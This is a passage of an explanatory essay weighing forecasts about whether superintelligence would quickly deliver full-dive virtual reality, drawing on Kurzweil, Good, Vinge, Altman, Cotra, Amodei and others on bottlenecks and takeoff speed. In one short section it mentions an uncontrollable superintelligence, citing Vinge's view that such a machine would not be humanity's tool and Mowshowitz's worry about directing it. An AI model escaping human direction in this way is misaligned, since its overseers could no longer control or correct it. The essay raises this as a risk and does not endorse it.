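# Would artificial superintelligence quickly bring full-dive virtual reality?

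## The claim and its terms

Full-dive virtual reality is an imagined technology that would feed a simulated world directly into a person's nervous system and read their intended movements from there. The user would lie still while experiencing walking, eating or flying in a simulated body. Nobody has built such a system. People discuss it mostly on internet forums about future technology, where the debate over when it might arrive has become largely a debate about artificial intelligence.

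On r/singularity, a Reddit forum for people who expect very rapid technological change, users often claim that we will probably get full dive with AGI and probably won't without it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do nearly all human cognitive work about as well as skilled people. PulseAugur's *AI Acceleration Fuels Speculation on Immersive Virtual Reality Timelines* reproduces a question from a forum user who assumes this link and asks when fully immersive simulations will come, given how fast AI is accelerating. Some enthusiasts expect full dive three months after the first superhuman AI, arguing that anything so much cleverer than people would find ways around supply chains and factory lead times. Sceptics on the same forum answer that somebody still has to mine the materials and build the factories.

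Full dive is a convenient test case because it is hard to build, far off and easy to picture. Forecasters apply the same reasoning to nanotechnology, the defeat of ageing and most other distant technologies.

### Full dive and headsets

In full-dive virtual reality, a device stimulates the nervous system directly so that the user sees, hears and feels a simulated world. The device also reads the user's intended movements, while the real body stays at rest. In *The Web Within Us*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (1999) imagined doing this with billions of microscopic robots, or nanobots, inside the brain. In his account, the nanobots do nothing in ordinary life. When the user wants to enter a virtual world, they suppress the signals from the real senses and substitute signals that fit the virtual one. If the user then tries to move an arm, the nanobots intercept the brain's commands,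 keep the real arm still, move a virtual arm instead, and supply the sights, sounds and touches that the movement would have produced.

A headset's screens and speakers produce ordinary light and sound, which the user's own eyes and ears turn into nerve signals. Gloves or hand controllers track the user's physical movements. Headset designers therefore don't need to know how the brain encodes a colour or the feel of wet grass, but full-dive designers do, and much of the difficulty starts with that requirement. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Virtual Reality* entry, last updated in 2024, makes the same distinction between the helmet and gloves that people can buy and a direct electronic interface with the brain, which it lists as "not yet available in the real world".

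Looser definitions of full dive give earlier dates that have little to do with superintelligence. The essay *Thoughts on FDVR* expects full dive, or an early form of it, within two or three decades from a combination of better headsets, spatial audio, scent devices, pressure suits and floor tiles that move under the user's feet. It calls the route through superintelligence and nanobots "insane". It grants that a brain chip could do the whole job, but considers that more complicated than combining the other devices. On this definition, the second half of the forum slogan is false, because people could reach full dive without AGI. But the essay offers no method for simulating taste and no clear explanation of how a suit would stop a hand at a virtual wall, and users would still have to move their real bodies. It describes an extremely good headset room, and the argument about superintelligence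 only becomes interesting under the stricter definition, where full dive works through the nervous system.

### Where the idea comes from

Writers imagined artificial sensation long before anyone could compute it. In Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt's 1930 story "The City of the Living Dead", people of the future spend their lives encased in silver wires that supply their sensory input. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) gave the idea its modern form. Its characters "jack in" to a data network and also use a device called simstim, short for simulated stimulation. Hendrix's *SimStim in William Gibson's Neuromancer* explains that the hacker Case receives everything his partner Molly senses, as she senses it, but cannot hear her thoughts or control what she does. Simstim therefore provides the sensory input of full dive but not the user's control over movement.

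The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *VRMMORPG* credits the phrase "full dive" to *Sword Art Online*, a Japanese series by Reki Kawahara that began as a web novel in 2002, reached print in 2009 and became an animated television series in 2012. In the story, players wear a helmet that acts on all five senses through the brain, and discover that they cannot log out. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, named the series among his inspirations.

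The abbreviation FDVR is much less widely used. *Thoughts on FDVR* reports that almost nobody outside r/singularity used it and that a search found no research mentioning it. Its author had also never heard of a professor working towards full dive, even as a distant goal. This was one person's search, not a survey, but it is consistent with what scientists who work on brain interfaces write about, which is paralysis, blindness or speech. Anyone judging the prospects of full dive has to rely on evidence from that work.

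Kurzweil calls it "full-immersion virtual reality", and most of the dates in circulation derive from his. In the 1999 essay he wrote that by 2030 going to a website would mean entering a virtual environment as detailed and subtle as the real one. A year later, in an interview with Kirkpatrick, *Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he again said 2030 and specified that all the senses would be involved. In February 2008 he put it 25 years away. The blog post *VR in Your Brain by 2033* (2008) quotes his reasoning that over that time computing would improve a billion-fold and devices would shrink by a factor of 100,000, making computers small enough to work inside the brain. A billion-fold gain in 25 years means a doubling about every ten months. The Irish Times' *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss* and a Business Standard review of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, both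 report that he predicts such nanobots for the 2030s.

The date has slipped by less than ten years over a quarter of a century, which is modest for a forecast of this kind. His account of what comes first changed more. In 1999 he based the forecast on trends in the price and size of computers, and he expected nanobots also to scan living brains from the inside so that engineers could copy what they found and build machines with human-level intelligence. In the 2024 book the AI arrives first. Kurzweil expects it to surpass all humans at every human skill by 2029, with the nanobots following in the 2030s. Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes the book's forecast for 2045, when people "aided by superhuman AI" will engineer interfaces that extend the brain with virtual neurons in the cloud. He calls this last stage the singularity, which Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is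 Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) describes as the merging of humans and machines, so 2045 is not his date for superintelligence. The forum slogan keeps this newer order but drops the dates, so that full dive comes some fixed time after superintelligence, whenever that is.

At least one publisher of the older, trend-based forecast now doubts it. The website Future Timeline used to list full immersion for 2039, largely on Kurzweil's authority. In *Virtual Reality (VR) and Full-Immersion Virtual Reality (FIVR)*, its administrator, wjfox, said he would rewrite the entry because, after twelve years of writing about the future, he now thought the date highly unlikely. He estimated that, on the current trend, computers might shrink to the size of blood cells in the late 2040s. Manufacturers would then still have to produce them in vast numbers, and the devices would have to work together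 in real time inside the brain, whose blood supply has a barrier against foreign objects. He guessed that laboratory research on mice or primates might happen between 2040 and 2050, and that human use would come later.

These estimates come from one enthusiast and assume that research proceeds at human speed. If they are even roughly right, they help explain the slogan's appeal. People who still hope for full dive within a few decades, but no longer expect the current trend to deliver it, need something that would speed up progress, and superintelligence is the obvious candidate.

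### Superintelligence and takeoff speed

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a population of them, far better than the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work. The difference between superintelligence and AGI matters for this argument, though forum posts often use the terms interchangeably. AGI would add a very large number of competent researchers, since anyone with enough computers could run many copies. Superintelligence would add researchers who can find solutions that no human team would have found. Kurzweil's standard for 2029, better than all humans at every skill, is well above AGI in this sense and close to superintelligence.

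Both definitions cover only cognitive work, so neither assumes that a superintelligence has hands, a laboratory, a chip factory or a patient who has agreed to surgery. It might gain access to all of these, or design robots that make hands unnecessary, but doing so would take additional time after it arrived.

Takeoff speed is the usual term for how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, and also for how quickly the rest of the world changes as a result. People who speak of a "fast takeoff" often mean both. The two speeds can be very different, since software might improve a great deal in a few months, while a hospital usually takes longer than that to build.

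### Two arguments in one

If superintelligence brings full dive, the wait for it will be the time until superintelligence plus a lag while the technology is developed. The hope that full dive will come soon rests on two separate arguments. The first is that AI will soon become superintelligent, most likely because AI systems will take over the research that improves AI. The second is that a superintelligence would develop hard technologies quickly, making the lag short.

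In a 1999 essay, Kurzweil asks the reader to imagine a million scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's. They would first find ways to make themselves more intelligent and faster still. Once they were a million times more intelligent and faster, "an hour could result in a century of progress". A million hours is about 114 years, so the extra speed alone accounts for the century. The calculation holds if progress consists of thinking. But if the next step requires nerve cells to grow around an implant for a month, thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait, which would feel like 83,000 years to scientists who think a million times faster.

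Even if the scientists improved their own minds just as Kurzweil imagines, they might not make a century of progress within an hour. *We Are the Borg*, a review of his 2024 book in *The American Scholar*, makes this point. "There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes", the reviewer writes, referring to the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. However fast farmers exchange information, the plants still need a season to grow. A drug that looks excellent on a computer still needs testing on living creatures. These limits are compatible with AI becoming far more intelligent than people, so a reader could accept superintelligence by 2030 and still expect full dive in 2060. It would be just as coherent to expect superintelligence late in the century and full dive very soon after it.

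Doubts about the lag also differ. In the discussion that wjfox started, a member named Yuli Ban wrote: "Barring AGI, I don't see it happening in the next twenty years." Quoted alone, that is the forum slogan, but he went on to argue that even a working system would spread slowly, because governments and companies would have no reason to put billions of people into it, and that AGI would change this only if the AGI itself insisted on it. His worry is about mass adoption, and the lag to that could be far longer than the lag to the first successful dive by a single volunteer.

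The length of the lag depends on how much work remains and how much of it a superintelligence could speed up. Suppose, for illustration, that human researchers alone would need sixty years to reach full dive. If superintelligence made every part of the work ten times faster, the lag would be six years. But if fifteen of the sixty years were spent on steps that nothing can shorten and that must happen one after another, such as healing, long-term safety follow-up or construction, the lag would be at least fifteen years. People who agree about when superintelligence will arrive can therefore disagree by decades about full dive, and their estimates fall into roughly three groups.

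- **A few years.** A superintelligence would find routes around most of the slow steps, and full dive and technologies like it would follow within a few years of its arrival.
- **A century in a decade.** AI researchers in huge numbers would compress about a hundred years of progress into ten, with physical work slowing them down considerably but not stopping them.
- **The pace of the physical world.** Experiments, clinical trials, factories and institutions would set the speed, so that technology would advance much more slowly than the intelligence behind it.

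## The case for full-dive virtual reality within a few years of superintelligence

People who expect full dive within a few years of superintelligence believe technology advances slowly mainly because good researchers are scarce and humans think slowly. They argue that if machines could supply as much research talent as anyone wanted, most of the delay between an idea and a working device would disappear.

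### The last invention

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. On this reasoning, people don't have to work out how to build full-dive virtual reality, because the machine will. The argument doesn't depend on Good's mistaken prediction that the machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

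In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) took up Good's passage and gave a reason to expect faster change. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work, he wrote, because each variation has to be tested in the world. People can run the tests in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such tests far faster than people do would be as far ahead of them as they are of animals. Vinge therefore thought developments that had seemed "a million years" away would likely happen within a century.

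That is ten thousand times the ordinary pace if progress is spread evenly, and a project that would take human researchers sixty years would take about two days. Vinge didn't claim that progress would be even, and he admitted that he had "only analogies" for the first months. But the figure explains why people who accept his premise seldom worry about how hard any particular device would be to build. Vinge also counted very close links between people and computers among four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. If that route came first, some of the hardware for full dive would exist before superintelligence did.

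In a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence would probably soon develop any technology that people can now foresee. His examples include fully realistic virtual reality. He later used the term "technological maturity" for a state in which a civilisation has close to the greatest feasible control over nature. If full dive is possible, a technologically mature civilisation could build it. But the concept doesn't include a timescale for reaching maturity, so the forecast of a few years needs further support.

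### What Altman and Cotra expect

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came close to predicting full dive. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he suggested that by 2035 people might go from a major breakthrough in materials science one year to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" the next. Such interfaces would carry a lot of information between brain and computer, as full dive would require in both directions. He added that some people will probably decide to "plug in". He reasoned that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, that both will become abundant in the 2030s, and that the rate of progress will be quite different if AI allows a decade of research in a year or a month.

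Altman's forecast about interfaces begins with "maybe", and he gives no engineering argument for it. He also writes that people and machines will merge slowly, so he is less committed to this view than the forecast alone suggests.

Altman also has an interest in the subject, because he runs a company that would supply the AI and co-founded one that would sell the interface. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) names him as a co-founder, "in a personal capacity", of Merge Labs, which is trying to develop brain interfaces with much higher bandwidth. OpenAI invested in Merge Labs and expects AI to speed up its neuroscience and device engineering. The company raised $252 million in its first round, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. It is less clear whether Altman owns part of it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge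 Labs* (2026) cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that he was on the founding team but would not invest. Founders can hold shares without investing, though, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a shareholding. Merge Labs itself is more cautious about timing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* describes it as still in an early research phase and reports that it admits there is a long road ahead.

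Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting and strategy since 2018, makes a firmer claim. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her as expecting a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technologies radically faster than people could. "A year or two into this process", she writes, they will likely have spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. She doesn't mention full dive, but Kurzweil's version of it needs roughly this kind of nanotechnology. In a February 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, she saw a good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers, which would mean about 10,000 years of progress in 25.

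### How intelligence would become technology

A superintelligence might develop a full-dive device quickly partly because many copies of it could work at once. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, estimate that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce by 100,000. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts a smaller but earlier increase, with the effective workforce of each leading American AI company growing from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AIs that work without sleep. Some of these workers would improve AI itself, so the workforce would become more capable as it grew.

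Each copy could also think faster than a person. Vinge doubted that speed would be enough, and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and used "strong superhumanity" for minds that think better. Full dive would probably need both speed and better thinking. Fast thinking would get through the enormous amount of design work, but nobody knows how to make a brain feel wet grass that isn't there, and finding out may take a better mind.

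Superintelligence would also make it easier to combine knowledge from different fields. A full-dive project would need neuroscientists, chip designers, immunologists, surgeons and materials scientists, and human specialists spend much of their time explaining things to one another. Cotra expects that, probably in the early 2030s, an AI will beat the best human experts at everything they can do remotely from a computer, from virology to software engineering. Every copy of it would know all the fields, so a copy designing an electrode could account for how brain tissue scars around it without waiting for a colleague's advice.

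Such a workforce should also waste fewer experiments. The essay *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* argues that a very intelligent AI would make the best possible use of scarce physical labour and replace some of it with simulations. Even after allowing for diminishing returns, it predicts 300 years of technological growth in a decade. At that pace, sixty years of human work on full dive would take two. That estimate depends on how good the simulations are, though, and the accuracy of a brain simulation is limited by the existing measurements of real brains.

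The mining and manufacturing would still have to be done, and Altman suggests that robots could do it. People might have to make the first million humanoid robots in the old-fashioned way, but those robots could then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories. They would also build more robots, enlarging the workforce with each generation, and the new robots would build more chip factories and data centres. They could presumably build neuroscience laboratories too.

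Cotra describes the same loop in more detail on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She distinguishes three stages in the automation of any sector:

- **Adequacy:** machines can keep the sector going without people, however badly.
- **Parity:** removing the machines would slow the sector more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** the sector would do better with no people in it, as a chess team does now.

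She applies the three stages first to AI research and then to AI production, meaning the chip factories, power plants and everything else that AI depends on. She thinks adequacy in research may be very close and expects parity perhaps a couple of years later. By then millions of AIs would be doing the research that thousands of people do today, and supremacy in research would follow within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need, so automating production would mainly require making enough robots and installing AI in enough places. She told 80,000 Hours that AI might fully automate this production within one or two years of surpassing the best experts, though she was very unsure how hard it would be.

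Cotra argues that supremacy in production would imply supremacy at any physical task whose success an alien could judge, such as mining ore or sending something into space. Full dive doesn't quite fit that description, because an alien could confirm that a device was stimulating a brain, but only the user could report whether the result felt like walking on a beach. People would have to stay in the project as test subjects even if they could contribute nothing as engineers.

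Forecasters who know this argument well disagree widely about the robots. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself running without people, is more likely than not within ten years. In the same discussion, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. If Lee is right, full dive could still come quickly, but people would have to build most of it.

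### Why lists of bottlenecks fail to persuade them

The known obstacles to full dive are problems that human engineers haven't solved, so they are much weaker evidence about what a far better engineer could do than about what humans can do. A superintelligence might also find a way around some of these obstacles instead of solving them. In 1700, unreliable wind was the main obstacle to crossing the Atlantic on schedule, and steamships later overcame it by using engines instead of sails.

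A superintelligence might avoid obstacles to full dive in the same way. Brain surgery and the healing that follows look like fixed delays if the device has to sit inside the skull. But human researchers have already thought of trying to work from outside it, and Merge Labs is concentrating on non-invasive technology, according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody has shown that this can work well enough for full dive, but if it did, surgery would be unnecessary.

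Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect very fast growth are tired of hearing others assume that bottlenecks must exist. When they look into a specific bottleneck, they find that it might lower economic growth from a peak of 1,000% a year, but they find no reason for growth to stop at today's 2%, or even at 10%. They add that 2% is already very fast by historical standards, since growth in 3000 BC may have been about 0.1%.

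People who expect slower change explain this confidence by arguing that detailed stories of rapid change always leave out obstacles their writers couldn't foresee. They point out that electricity, television and computers each changed daily life, yet growth in the richest economies stayed at about 2%. Cotra, who admits that she leans towards expecting fast change, thinks each camp has a ready-made theory of why the other goes wrong, and that this is part of why years of argument have changed so few minds.

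Distrust of lists of obstacles is most convincing where the obstacle is ignorance. It is less convincing where the question is about what happens over time, such as whether an implant is still safe after ten years in a living brain. The reply that a better engineer would find a way can also be made to any objection, so it doesn't help decide whether the lag would be two years or twelve.

### The argument under a scenario

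In February 2025 the blogger L Rudolf L published *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, a detailed work of speculative fiction in which AI transforms the economy but daily life stays recognisable into the 2030s. One commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that AI progress in the story "seems to mysteriously decelerate around 2030" and predicted a much stranger world.

L Rudolf L replied that progress in the scenario doesn't slow down. After about 2028, AI systems do AI research at unprecedented speed and raw intelligence keeps rising. But the systems still sometimes need expensive experiments, and people hardly notice the improvement because by then "basically nothing is bottlenecked by raw intelligence anymore". The other writer responded that they had "a big disagreement about the real-world effects of superintelligence". This writer agreed that many things would hold AI back but, after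 trying to estimate their combined effect, still expected a robot economy to be growing as fast as grass within a year or two. L Rudolf L seemed to expect one that doubles about once a year for decades.

In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, robots on Mars are on course to cover the planet by 2055. Another commenter calculated that one square mile of robotic factory would cover basically the whole surface after about 25 doublings. A factory could double in about a year with technology slightly better than today's, since Tesla's factories took about that long to build and to produce their own weight in material. Grass and algae double in a week or less, and at that speed 25 doublings would take six months instead of 25 years. The commenter concluded that the dispute is about whether progress stops near human level or whether superhuman AI invents "vastly superhuman industrial tech".

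L Rudolf L's claim that intelligence stops mattering seems too strong. If experiments are slow and expensive, choosing the right ones matters more, and a better mind would presumably choose better. But no amount of intelligence can settle some questions without new measurements. A reader objected to a passage in which AI unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, because physicists already have plenty of candidate theories but lack the data to choose between them. Getting that data would take energies far beyond any foreseeable machine. Full dive is in a better position because its data would come from living brains, which researchers can already study, though slowly.

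Grass proves that matter can copy itself within a week, but not that anything able to make computer chips could do so. For this reason, Epoch AI treats comparisons like this one with biology as weak evidence. The forecast of grass-like growth within a year or two therefore assumes much of the technological leap the commenters were arguing about.

Full dive might even benefit if factories turned out to be slow. One comment in the thread predicted that virtual reality and brain implants would be "a very big deal" because they could give people experiences that would otherwise be "expensive in atoms". A simulated palace, for example, requires no stone, so demand for full dive could be greatest if intelligence became cheap while physical goods stayed expensive.

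### What the argument leaves out

Good's conclusion depended on the machine being docile. Vinge thought it would not be, and wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Altman in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accepts the loop of robots building robots but accuses Altman of skipping the hard part, which is getting such systems to do what people want. He also doesn't expect people to merge with machines, because a person connected to a far better mind would contribute nothing, just as human partners now contribute nothing to a chess computer. That is a good objection to using brain interfaces to keep up with AI, but it matters less for full dive, which people would use for enjoyment. The problem of control matters more, because a superintelligence that could build full dive in two years might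 never do so if nobody could direct its work.

Even with an obedient superintelligence, the forecast of full-dive virtual reality within a few years lacks an estimate of how hard the technology is to invent. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI will race far ahead of human experts once it automates AI research. But it criticizes the further claim that many brilliant workers would produce a particular invention within a couple of years, because people who make these forecasts almost never try to work out how hard the invention is.

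Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology concretely, state what the AI can do, how many copies run and what machinery they control, and then estimate the time or resources required. Similar work that didn't involve AI has succeeded. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Epoch AI acknowledges, however, that it picked its examples from the successes. The only public study it could think of that adds explicit assumptions about AI is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could double within weeks.

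Epoch AI suggests a way to estimate how quickly a superintelligence could develop a technology without having to understand the superintelligence, which is to imagine a billion AIs that merely match the best human experts. If they could develop the technology within a few years, a billion much cleverer ones could too. For full dive, the estimate would begin with how many nerve cells a device must reach, how precisely it must stimulate them and how long it must work without harming the user. These figures matter because a device that needed a few thousand well-placed contacts would be a very different project from one that needed billions, even for a superintelligence. Altman's essay doesn't include them, and neither does the passage from Cotra that Epoch AI quotes.

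## The case for a century of progress in a decade

A more moderate group of forecasters accepts that experiments, factories and patients would slow a superintelligence down, but still expects technology to advance about ten times faster than today. Among the main defenders of this figure, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience, starts from how biologists make discoveries, while the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse start from an equation that economists use to describe research.

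### What limits a very capable AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asks what would happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Millions of copies would run at once, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. The copies would have no bodies, but they could do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials, controlling laboratory robots and telling human assistants which experiments to run. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would be more than AGI and arguably a modest form of superintelligence.

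Amodei argues that these geniuses would not transform the world within days, because building hardware and experimenting on living things take time. He also argues that they would add more than a little, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much sooner. To find an answer in between, he borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning what a bit more of one input, such as labour, land or capital, adds when the others stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much being smarter would help with a given task and how soon.

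He lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent system:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals don't grow faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing, and thinking harder doesn't replace it.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system small errors compound so quickly that a huge increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly.
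- People set limits through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws cap some quantities, such as how many transistors fit reliably on a square centimetre of chip.

Most of these would affect full dive. Its developers would have to wait for animals to recover from surgery, collect recordings from living brains, and get permission to put devices into healthy people.

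Amodei expects a powerful AI to be heavily constrained by these limits at first, then to find ways around many of them. It might develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, build instruments that collect the missing data, or help improve the clinical trial system. Of the limits, only the physical laws are absolute. The delay before full dive would then depend on how long it takes to find and build these workarounds, and his list of limits isn't enough to determine that.

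### Fifty to a hundred years of biology

In biology, he estimates that researchers make roughly one major discovery a year that opens up a whole field, usually a new way to measure living systems or to intervene in them precisely. Examples include genome sequencing, better microscopes and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes in living organisms. These discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology, and he thinks most of the rest follows from them. He believes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

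His evidence is that, historically, the same few people have often made several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects also tend to be small and poorly funded, so money doesn't seem to have been the main constraint. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large AI workforce could pursue many of them at once.

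From this Amodei guesses that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a forecast he calls the "compressed 21st century". The CRISPR case shows that an important idea can go unnoticed in published results for decades. How many other such ideas exist is harder to know, because people only notice a missed opportunity once somebody has taken it. But the forecast depends less than it seems to on his claim that everything else follows from the big discoveries. If half of progress sped up tenfold and the other half not at all, biology would still advance 5.5 times as fast, or 55 years in a decade.

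He doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up because more thinking can't remove some delays. Researchers have to build equipment, run an experiment, learn something they couldn't have deduced, and try again, and some minimum number of these rounds is unavoidable. He is therefore very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in a single year. Yet he is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, which is at least as fast on average, because a decade leaves time for several rounds of animal experiments and a single year doesn't. Thousands of projects could also go through their rounds in parallel during that decade.

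Running many projects in parallel helps a single technology less than it helps biology as a whole. Thousands of parallel projects could produce a thousand years of discoveries in a decade even if each project took eight years. Full dive would be one of those projects, or a chain of several, so its date would depend on how many rounds of work it needed and how long each round took.

Amodei thinks clinical trials would be a smaller obstacle than people assume. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Treatments with large effects go through faster, and regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. A working full-dive device would have an unmistakable effect, because users would feel that they were somewhere else. But harms that appear only after many years would still take that long to detect,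 however large the benefit. Amodei notes the same problem with ageing, where AI might double the human lifespan within the decade without anyone being able to tell, because people would not yet have lived long enough.

### What he expects from neuroscience

Amodei applies the same forecast and reasoning to neuroscience. He argues that a few new tools for measuring the brain and intervening in it drive the field, and that AI would produce such tools faster. He expects progress along four routes: drugs and genetics, fine-grained measurement and control of neurons, theories of how the brain computes, and better psychological treatment.

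The route that full dive needs most is measuring and controlling the activity of large numbers of individual neurons. Researchers can already do this on a small scale in live animals, with probes or with optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire by shining light on it. More ambitious proposals include molecular "ticker tapes" that would record the firing of many neurons inside the cells themselves. In a footnote, Amodei adds that AI-driven advances in materials and miniaturisation might also bring better implanted devices.

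Theories of how the brain computes would help engineers encode artificial sensations, and Amodei thinks research on artificial neural networks could help scientists develop those theories faster. Scientists can experiment freely on artificial networks, while experiments on biological ones often require cutting into an animal's brain. He mentions a computational mechanism that researchers found first in AI systems and later in the brains of mice as one sign that the lessons carry over.

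He doesn't discuss full dive, and his predictions for neuroscience are mostly medical. He expects cures for most mental illness and a better everyday state of mind for healthy people, much of which drugs might achieve without a brain interface. He does discuss mind uploading, which would copy the pattern of a whole brain into software. He considers it almost certainly possible in principle but thinks technical and social difficulties probably put it beyond the 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI.

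Amodei expects better implants within ten years, but not uploading. Full dive falls between the two in difficulty. It wouldn't require a copy of the whole brain, but it would require far more detailed control of the senses than treating depression does. A reader who accepts everything Amodei says about neuroscience could therefore expect full dive either within ten years or later.

### Has he changed his mind?

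Amodei kept this forecast in his 2026 essays. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, repeats his definition of powerful AI and says people will likely get a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade. He thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further off, and warns in a footnote that many of its social consequences may appear a few years after the technology does. The essay is mainly about danger, and it uses the optimistic forecast as a reason to worry about how fast the world will have to adapt. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

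His public statements have become blunter. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports his prediction that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. In a video for investors before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Financial Express, *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*).

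His dates have hardly changed. In 2024 he wrote that, if powerful AI came very soon, all this might happen within 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. But most of the hedging is gone. In 2024 he counted the years only from the arrival of powerful AI, and he expected some rare cancers to persist and existing damage from Alzheimer's to be very difficult to reverse. He also has a reason to sound confident to people who are buying shares in his company.

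NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?* reports that drug companies doubt the timetable. They argue that laboratory work, animal tests, human trials and approval make up a large part of the 10 to 12 years it takes to develop a drug. At that pace, a drug begun in 2026 would reach patients just before his deadline or after it. His forecast therefore requires faster testing as well as faster discovery, and any similar forecast for a brain implant would too.

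### The reply from people who expect faster change

Those who expect full dive within a few years of superintelligence object that Amodei seems to imagine AIs somewhat cleverer than the best people for the whole of his 5 to 10 years, with no intelligence explosion to follow. In another footnote, Amodei says he expects powerful AI to create still more powerful AI, but thinks this will affect the rest of science less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will determine the pace by then.

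His critics reply that he can't know that extra intelligence would stop helping. He would have to rule out any way to speed up or avoid the remaining bottlenecks, even one that took far more intellectual effort to find than civilisation has ever spent on any subject. They add that if a handful of new tools can overcome complexity and missing data in biology, as he argues, a superintelligence might find equally powerful tools in other fields. Robots that ran experiments ten times faster than human technicians would weaken one of his five limits, and molecular nanotechnology might weaken several.

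This is a good reply to the claim that there is a fixed limit, but Amodei's forecast depends on the weaker claim that finding, building and testing workarounds would take years. Researchers would still have to compare a better substitute for animal experiments with real animals before anyone trusted it with a human brain. Critics are right that Amodei hasn't shown how long this would take, but they give no proof that it would be quick.

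Amodei's caution may also partly reflect what he wants to happen. He expects some readers to find his picture tame and says that tame is good, because the pace he describes is probably close to the fastest society could absorb without extreme turbulence. He also assumes that a well-behaved AI would refuse to break laws or disrupt society to get results sooner. He is therefore answering a slightly different question from how fast technology could move if nobody held it back.

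### A model of research

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, try to calculate the speed-up. They use what economists call an idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of technological progress to research effort and to how much people have already discovered:

growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here A is the level of technology. Economists measure it by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. S is research effort, and α is a constant that makes the equation fit current growth.

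The exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.75 on S, a hundred times as much effort in a given year produces only about thirty times as much progress, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's results. The negative exponent on A means that each advance makes the next one harder, because people tend to find the easy ideas first. As evidence, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate.

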